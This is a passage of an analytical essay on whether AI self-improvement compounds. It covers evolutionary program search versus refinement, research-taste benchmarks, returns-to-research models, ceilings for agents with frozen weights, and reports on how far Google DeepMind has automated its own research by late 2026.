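| Planning data transfers between clouds | 0.99–1.05 |
| Packing circles | 1.01–1.04 |
| Scheduling database transactions | 1.02–1.04 |
| Scheduling for language-model servers | 1.00 |

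Evolution had a large advantage only on the Heilbronn problem, which asks how to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues think that editing a good program keeps improving results on this problem, while on the other tasks writing a new program works almost as well. Evolution had no advantage on the language-model server task, which is the most relevant to AI infrastructure.

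These figures probably understate what evolution can do. The comparison covered only about a fifth of the programs in the evolutionary runs, because the researchers didn't have enough independent samples to match the rest. By then sampling had nearly stopped improving on most tasks, while evolution was still making progress.

*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) found the same pattern with programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity. With 64 proposals per run, evolution kept improving, while prompting alone gained little after the first few. But the experiment measured the budget in proposals, so evolution may have used more compute.

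A model can also correct its own programs without keeping an archive. In *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) gave several methods 600,000 tokens for each of 40 contest problems, or about $4 per problem with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the table, "refinement" means the model revises a program after seeing its test results.

| Method | Programs tested per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
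| ShinkaEvolve, with archive programs in the prompts | 27 | 1,402 |
| Independent sampling, with no revisions | 96 | 1,426 |
| Refinement in one continuous chain | 36 | 1,458 |
| FlashEvolve: short refinement attempts, most of them starting from the best program so far | 41 | 1,542 |
| Short refinement attempts, each starting from scratch | 54 | 1,560 |

Short refinement attempts clearly beat both independent sampling and the archive. The two versions of short refinement scored about the same, so returning to the best program of the whole search brought no measurable benefit. The version that started each attempt from scratch beat sampling by 133 points, even though each attempt had only six steps.

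The error messages probably explain part of this. When Xu and colleagues removed the messages and the results for individual tests, the model's next revision fully repaired a partly failing program 36% of the time, compared with 52% when they were included. This information can help a model choose a better next change, although the final scores in this experiment didn't differ clearly.

However, ShinkaEvolve tested only 27 programs per problem, which gives an archive little time to become useful. AlphaEvolve typically uses thousands of model outputs. Even with twice as many tokens, ShinkaEvolve trailed FlashEvolve by 108 points, but nobody has published such a comparison at AlphaEvolve's scale.

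Together, these studies support the idea that AI can improve programs through a series of local changes without a long-range plan. They give much less support to the idea that the improvement comes from a large archive and many generations. On most of the tasks, the model's own knowledge and a few informed revisions accounted for most of the result.

### What better choices of experiment could save

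A system that predicted results more accurately would need fewer tests. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how much compute better prediction can save in AI research. They gave 20 models eight open-ended research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent carried out every experiment, so differences in programming skill didn't affect the comparison. Each run could use up to 40 hours on an H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

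They also recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. A researcher who reaches the same score with half the sequential computing has a compute multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, so it would need about 17 hours to match an expert who needed all 40. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, which corresponds to about 35 hours down to 9.

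Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. The improvement in their final scores on the problems has not sped up in the same way. The two measures can differ because extra compute often brings diminishing gains, so a slightly better score can take much more compute to reach.

*TasteVal* compares models with experts, who already choose experiments carefully, so the saving over a blind search is probably much larger. Foresight matters more when tests are expensive. A poor guess about a kernel wastes a quick timing test, but a poor guess about the frontier training run in the invented example would waste $240 million. Better foresight could therefore make evolutionary search practical for parts of AI that are now too expensive to test repeatedly.

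Models seem worse at choosing which problems to work on. *TasteVal* doesn't test this, because its researchers supply the problem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and humans would agree on an estimated 77%.

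In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models write research proposals from the literature available in 2025 and compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models fell well short of the human research communities in both the ideas they proposed and the work they cited. Matching later publications is an imperfect measure of quality, since a good idea may be one that nobody else had.

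### What people still plan

People usually plan three parts of a search: the starting program, the evaluator and the goal. The starting program is the easiest to delegate. AlphaEvolve can begin with a few trivial lines, although Novikov and colleagues got better results on some matrix sizes when they put their own ideas into the first version. Another AI system can also supply the starting program. Xu and colleagues point out that the published ShinkaEvolve and EvoX results on these contest problems came from searches that started with programs by ALE-Agent, an earlier AI search.

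Advice in the prompt can matter as much as the starting program. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes the best known score and suggestions such as placing larger circles near the centre. Gideoni and colleagues found that ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with most of the advice removed.

The evaluator requires more planning because it also determines what the search can find. AlphaEvolve and the simpler methods all lowered the best known bound for one of AlphaEvolve's problems, an inequality from Fourier analysis, from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the search could consider a wider class of functions, and all the methods they tested reached 0.3482 with the same budget. This human reformulation improved the bound by roughly twenty times as much as the original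 searches had.

It is hard to tell how much planning of this kind contributed to AlphaEvolve's results. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025), a computer scientist at New York University, was impressed by the range of problems it had solved and by its need for only thousands of model outputs, compared with millions for FunSearch. But Davis noted that users can adjust many settings and that finding good ones may take a lot of skill and experimentation. Google DeepMind had not published how much human time the results took, how many attempts failed, or which problems showed no improvement.

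Davis also thought AlphaEvolve suited only a narrow range of problems, and called it "in no sense an agent" because it doesn't act on the world. Google now sells access to the system, which makes some of these doubts easier to investigate. A later study of 67 problems by Georgiev, Tao and colleagues, which Gideoni and colleagues cite, supports the concern about human help. It found that formulating a problem well, or telling AlphaEvolve about a relevant theorem, could determine whether the system improved a result or got stuck.

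People have kept the most control over the goal. Novikov and colleagues write that humans define "What?" and AlphaEvolve works out "How?". External mathematicians, including Terence Tao, suggested most of the open problems on which it found new results and advised on how to formulate them. In the infrastructure work, Google's engineers decided that a particular kernel was worth speeding up. AlphaEvolve could find a better way to divide the kernel's matrices, but it could not decide that another part of Gemini's training should come first.

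## Whether the gains compound

Gains accumulate if people keep choosing good targets and the search keeps finding improvements. Progress speeds up without extra people or chips only if each gain helps produce the next. A long list of improved kernels, schedulers and agents is evidence that gains have accumulated, but progress may not have sped up.

### A 1% gain each quarter

AlphaEvolve's kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%. If a search found another 1% saving every quarter, training after a year would take 0.99⁴ = 96.1% of its original time, making it 4.1% faster. Doubling the speed would take about 17 years.

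These gains multiply, but earlier ones don't make later ones easier to find. The growth rate rises only if a gain makes the next one larger, or quicker or easier to find. Faster training might do this by shortening the next round of improvement. The size of the effect depends on how much of each round is spent on training.

| What happens to the length of a round | Rounds in ten years | Training speed after ten years |
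|---|---|---|
| every round takes a quarter | 40 | 1.49 times |
| a tenth of the round is training, and only that part shrinks | 41 | 1.51 times |
| the whole round shrinks along with training time | 51 | 1.67 times |

In the last row, the rounds keep getting shorter, and in theory infinitely many of them fit into 25 years. Yet after ten years the result is only 12% better than with no feedback. It therefore takes a long time to distinguish weak acceleration from plain accumulation.

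A steady 1% is also a generous assumption, because the kernel took up only about 5% of training time and later savings would have to come from elsewhere.

### AlphaEvolve's feedback takes months

In the AlphaEvolve white paper, Novikov and colleagues called the gains "moderate" and wrote that the feedback loop for improving the next version of AlphaEvolve takes months.

A new kernel can improve the changes AlphaEvolve proposes only after several steps. Engineers have to check and install the kernel, a team has to train the next Gemini model with it, and that model has to replace the one that writes AlphaEvolve's changes.

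A faster kernel doesn't make the new model more skilful unless Google spends the saved computing on improving the model. Suppose a model's avoidable prediction error falls in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the computing used in training. Using 1% more computing then reduces that error by about 0.05%, which is far too little to notice in the quality of AlphaEvolve's proposals.

AlphaEvolve is nevertheless improving quickly, because the models it uses have become much better. Most of that improvement comes from the rest of Google's research, and AlphaEvolve's known contributions account for a small part.

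### Returns to research effort

Economists and AI forecasters describe the general problem with one number, r, the number of times that efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If S is the efficiency of AI software and R is all the research effort so far, then

S = Rʳ.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so effort arrives twice as fast. But the next doubling of S also requires more effort than the last, because R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes

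2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Progress accelerates by itself if r is above 1, and slows down without ever stopping if r is below 1. The formula can't hold forever when r is above 1. At r = 2, for example, it would give infinitely many doublings within 41 months, and physical limits would take effect before then.

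Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) puts r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with a middle value of 1.2. That range is too wide to tell whether progress would speed up or slow down.

Fast progress does not by itself show that returns are high. If efficiency and cumulative research effort both doubled every year, r would be exactly 1. If some of that progress came from having more chips for experiments, the researchers contributed less of it and r would be below 1.

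Nobody has measured r for an evolutionary search. The closest evidence comes from autoresearch, where running many more experiments brought almost no extra gain, so returns within a single training script seem to fall off quickly. Returns across a whole research field should fall off more slowly, because researchers who exhaust one script can move on to another problem.

### When experiments set the pace

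The calculation so far assumes that more AI researchers always means proportionally more research. They also need chips to test their ideas. A simple way to include this is to let the speed of research grow as Sᵃ. If a = 1, efficient software speeds up the whole of research, and if a = 0, it makes no difference because everyone is waiting for experiments. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the one before, and progress accelerates only if

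a × r > 1.

At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last if a = 1, but 26% more if a = 0.5. The same returns can therefore produce acceleration or slowdown, depending on how much the research relies on experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four AI labs to estimate whether researchers' work can replace computing power. In their basic model it could, but in a second model, which accounted for the growing size of experiments near the frontier, the two had to grow together. The answer therefore depends on whether small experiments are good enough substitutes for large ones, which is the problem of proxy experiments.

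Infrastructure searches have an advantage here because a faster kernel also reduces the compute needed for each experiment, which raises *a*. Choosing experiments better has the same effect. But if each new generation of models also needs larger tests, those tests use up the savings.

Buying more chips can make a low r harder to detect. Suppose r is 0.5, research speeds up in proportion to software efficiency, and the stock of chips doubles every year. Software efficiency would eventually double every year too, and its growth would slow only after growth in the chip stock slowed.

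### The stationarity dichotomy: a ceiling for frozen models

Most of the self-editing agents so far have frozen base models, and there the formal arguments are more definite. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, consider an agent that repeatedly revises a piece of work. Let V be the quality of the draft, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let ηₜ be the gain that round t is sure to bring on average. Since V can't exceed 1, the gains can't add up to more than the room that is left:

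η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V(starting draft).

An agent that starts at 0.6 can make at most eight gains of 0.05. After that, or well before, the gains have to shrink.

Under the stationarity dichotomy, if quality has a fixed ceiling, the gains must shrink towards zero, because gains that always stayed above some fixed positive amount would eventually exceed any ceiling. Sustaining gains above such an amount requires the set of changes that the agent can reach to keep growing. Even that isn't enough, since each addition to the set may help less than the last.

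They then apply this to a system with frozen weights W and a scaffold C that it can rewrite, and make two assumptions:

- Rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set of changes the agent can reach, even though W stays the same.
- There is a highest quality, V*(W), that no scaffold the model can build will exceed.

Under these assumptions the system must level off at or below V*(W), and only a change to the weights or the architecture can raise that limit. Before it levels off, its progress can be uneven or fast. An agent with a ceiling of 0.8 could start at 0.2, make gains of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16, doubling each time, and reach only 0.51. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues therefore warn auditors not to treat frozen weights as proof that an agent has stopped improving.

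The mathematics is simple, and a proof checker has confirmed the algebra, but the conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. Nobody knows how to calculate V*(W), so we can't use the theorem to determine whether the Darwin Gödel Machine's 50% was near the limit of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or far below it.

The 0-to-1 scale also matters a great deal, because the same progress can level off on that scale and grow exponentially on another. If an agent solves 50% of tasks, then 75%, then 87.5%, its gains halve each round, but the average number of tasks per failure doubles, from 2 to 4 to 8. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues accept that the ceiling result would not apply to an open-ended goal with no maximum score.

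In their model, adding more agents doesn't raise the ceiling if the system simply picks the best answer, because some agent could have reached that answer alone, only later. A majority vote could do better if the agents failed on different tasks. The researchers tested 30 agents, built from two Claude models with different feedback and random variation, on 55 repair tasks from SWE-bench Lite. On 23 of those tasks, at least half of the agents failed, so a majority vote would have failed too. This result doesn't cover ELITE, which merges compatible features from several agents instead of picking or voting.

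Going back to the same agents again and again has limits as well. Suppose that even the best weighted vote of a group fails 5% of its tasks, and that a system in each round uses an agent that does 10 points better than chance on the tasks it has weighted most heavily. That can't continue for more than

ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 0.1²) ≈ 150 rounds,

however much computing is available. The bound applies to a system that keeps every attempt and gives more weight to tasks that are still failing. Coding agents usually overwrite their old drafts instead.

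The observations fit the theory without confirming it. On SWE-bench Lite, each extra round of revision added less, but the remaining tasks were also harder. In 401 real programming sessions, the amount of changed code fell from one commit (a saved set of changes) to the next. The same happened in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools, so the pattern is not specific to frozen models. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have proposed, but not run, a better test: freezing the model, adding one scaffold feature at a time, and measuring both the gain per round and the number of tasks the agent can solve in many tries.

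Xue and Yang report a suggestive result from letting a model design its own improvement process while it worked. This approach beat fixed procedures with a strong model but did worse than them with a medium one. There was a similar difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in the Self-Taught Optimizer.

### Relative computability: a limit without a speed

Another limit is on which problems a self-rewriting program could ever solve, even with unlimited time. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) considers a system that can consult some source of answers, A, and defines C(A) as the class of all yes-or-no problems that some program with access to A can solve. If the system revises itself by ordinary computation, every working solver it produces can solve only problems in C(A), even if it also rewrites the part of itself that makes the revisions.

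For example, no ordinary program can decide for every possible program whether it will eventually stop. A coding agent can't overcome this limit, however many times it rewrites itself. Training doesn't remove the limit either, because the finished weights are a finite list of numbers that a programmer could in principle have typed in. Unlike the stationarity dichotomy, this limit doesn't depend on frozen weights.

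The theory leaves almost every practical question open. C(A) does not account for time or memory, so two solvers that solve the same problems count as equally capable even if one needs a second and the other a million years. An AI system could therefore become a billion times faster without leaving its class. Lu states that the theory puts no limit on the rate of future self-improvement.

The theory has more bearing on testing. Lu considers an agent that learns a rule from a teacher and asks when the agent can safely stop checking with the teacher. In a small example, the hidden rule looks at the last three binary digits of a number and reports whether the sum of certain digits is odd (1) or even (0). The agent asks about 3, 5 and 6 and gets the answers 0, 1 and 1. Two rules fit these answers. One checks whether the sum of the last two digits is odd, and the other reads the third digit from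 the end. The rules disagree about the number 1, so three correct answers don't establish which is right. The third answer followed from the first two, so it added no information. Asking about 1 instead of 6 would have identified the rule, and with it the answer for every number.

The agent can tell when it has asked enough only because it knows the form of the rule in advance. Lu proves that no general procedure can supply this knowledge for arbitrary programs, even when there are only two candidates. A loop can therefore acquire a correct improvement without being able to certify that it is correct, much as a Gödel machine must pass over improvements it can't prove. Special cases, such as the tile sizes in the Gemini kernel, avoid this problem because their form guarantees the right answer.

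Lu also ran a small experiment on changing the improver. After the kind of questions changed, a system that kept revising its method of choosing questions could guarantee on average 50% of its answers before it finished learning, compared with 9% for a system with a frozen method. But a simple rule that always chose the most useful question from the current sample did better than both and used less computation.

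### Gemini 4 and the state of things in late 2026

The AI labs don't keep their models frozen, so we can't infer from either theorem whether a whole lab will accelerate. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August 2026, discussed this twice in November. According to *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026), he said on the company's podcast that agents control part of the lab's computing budget and decide which experiments to run for the next Gemini model. *Deepmind* (Schock, 2026) reports that they also evaluate the results. Kavukcuoglu thought full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves in a continuing loop, was still far away.

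The *Financial Times* then published an interview on November 29. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's progress. But Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, points out that the phrase was the newspaper's summary, not a direct quotation, and that the interview gave no figure for how much the technique had helped.

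The two statements are compatible if the *Financial Times* used the term loosely. In these accounts, it covers any AI system that helps researchers design, tune or debug the next one, which is a much weaker condition than requiring the improver to become better at improving.

The pace of releases is also weak evidence of compounding. Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, but they differed in how they balanced speed against depth, so they were more likely variants from one development effort than four rounds in which each model built the next. Stronger evidence would be each generation taking less time and money than the last to achieve a similar improvement.

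In its chapter on the risks of automated research, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also finds that some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. Faisal, citing the same report, writes that AI now produces more than 75% of the lab's production code, and that the share of code changes with heavy AI input rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September.

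A large speedup in programming can produce a much smaller speedup in research, because programming is only part of the work. If programming takes up 40% of a research project and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole project takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 64% of its former time, so research is 1.56 times as fast. If programming takes up 20%, research is 1.22 times as fast. Most of the remaining time goes to choosing experiments, waiting for them and working out what they mean.

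Investors have been less cautious. *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On 'RSI'* (Efrati) reports that Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, called recursive self-improvement a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's spending. *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (Axios, 2026) reports that Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, left the company to lead OpenAI's work on the subject. A start-up called Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue it, and another, Discovery Loop, plans to use its research system first to improve its own AI architectures. These investors and companies expect self-improvement to accelerate progress, but their spending and hiring are not evidence that it does.

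In their September 2026 survey, Wu, Xu and colleagues found that existing systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones. They concluded that the studies they reviewed "do not yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement". The main obstacles they identified were poor feedback, updates that interfere with one another, and too little independent testing. IFP, a think tank in Washington, likewise found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but much less understanding of how far automation would speed up AI development.

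### How much of the labs' research is evolutionary search

Evolutionary search is probably a small part of what the labs now call self-improvement. The accounts describe agents that choose an experiment for a reason, run it and interpret the result. This kind of directed research depends on foresight much more than an evolutionary loop that draws parents from an archive does. When AI systems write most of the production code, they are mainly doing ordinary programming. Outsiders cannot calculate evolutionary search's share because Google has not said how much computing its research agents control or which experiments they run.

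The only published measurement of how much evolutionary search has cut Gemini's training time is the 1% reported in 2025. Other uses, such as chip design, either have no published figure or affect training only indirectly.

The boundary between search with little foresight and research directed by agents is not sharp. Karpathy's autoresearch has features of both, and an agent that directs its own research could also hand a narrow task, such as speeding up a kernel, to AlphaEvolve. Still, if future Gemini models arrive at an accelerating pace, that alone won't show that gains from search with little foresight can compound, because the agents' planning may account for most of the acceleration.

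### Acceleration or saturation

People have disagreed about whether the gains compound since the statistician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. *When AI Builds AI*, an expert workshop report from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says that some observers see today's AI-assisted research as the start of Good's feedback loop, while others see it as closer to human researchers using ordinary tools.

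The case for acceleration doesn't depend on any one component improving without limit. If AI made training code, data, experiment selection and hardware use each 20% more productive, and the effects multiplied, research would become about twice as productive. Each new base model can also raise the limit that its predecessor's scaffold was approaching. *TasteVal* found that models are quickly getting better at choosing experiments, which may ease the shortage of computing power for running them. Evolved improvers have sometimes worked on new tasks, as in *Hyperagents*. Weak acceleration looks like steady accumulation at first, so the absence of a visible speedup so far is only mild evidence against acceleration.

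People in the industry take this possibility seriously enough to want a way to slow down. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has published a joint statement on the subject. Its signatories find the effect of automated research hard to predict but see "a real risk that capability development rapidly accelerates" beyond human understanding or control. They argue that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone.

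Nearly every experiment that ran long enough supports the view that gains will saturate. With a fixed improver, the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains tapered off early. ELITE made most of its gains in one generation, and in *Hyperagents* an evolved improver's head start had almost disappeared after 200 iterations. Speeding up one component also leaves the rest of the process as slow as before. The largest improvements in coding agents came from new base models, which required training runs that no loop can repeat hundreds of times. AI has progressed quickly while spending on chips and researchers grew quickly, so progress may slow when growth in that spending slows.

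I find neither the case that gains compound nor the case that they level off decisive. Almost all the levelling off happened with a frozen model on a fixed benchmark, where the theory predicts it. The hopes for acceleration are about whole labs, and nobody has published the necessary measurements for those.

A decisive test would hold a lab's chips and staff constant and measure how long each of several successive doublings in efficiency takes. If the doublings came faster and faster, that would be evidence of acceleration, but if they slowed down, it would mean that past progress had relied on growing budgets.
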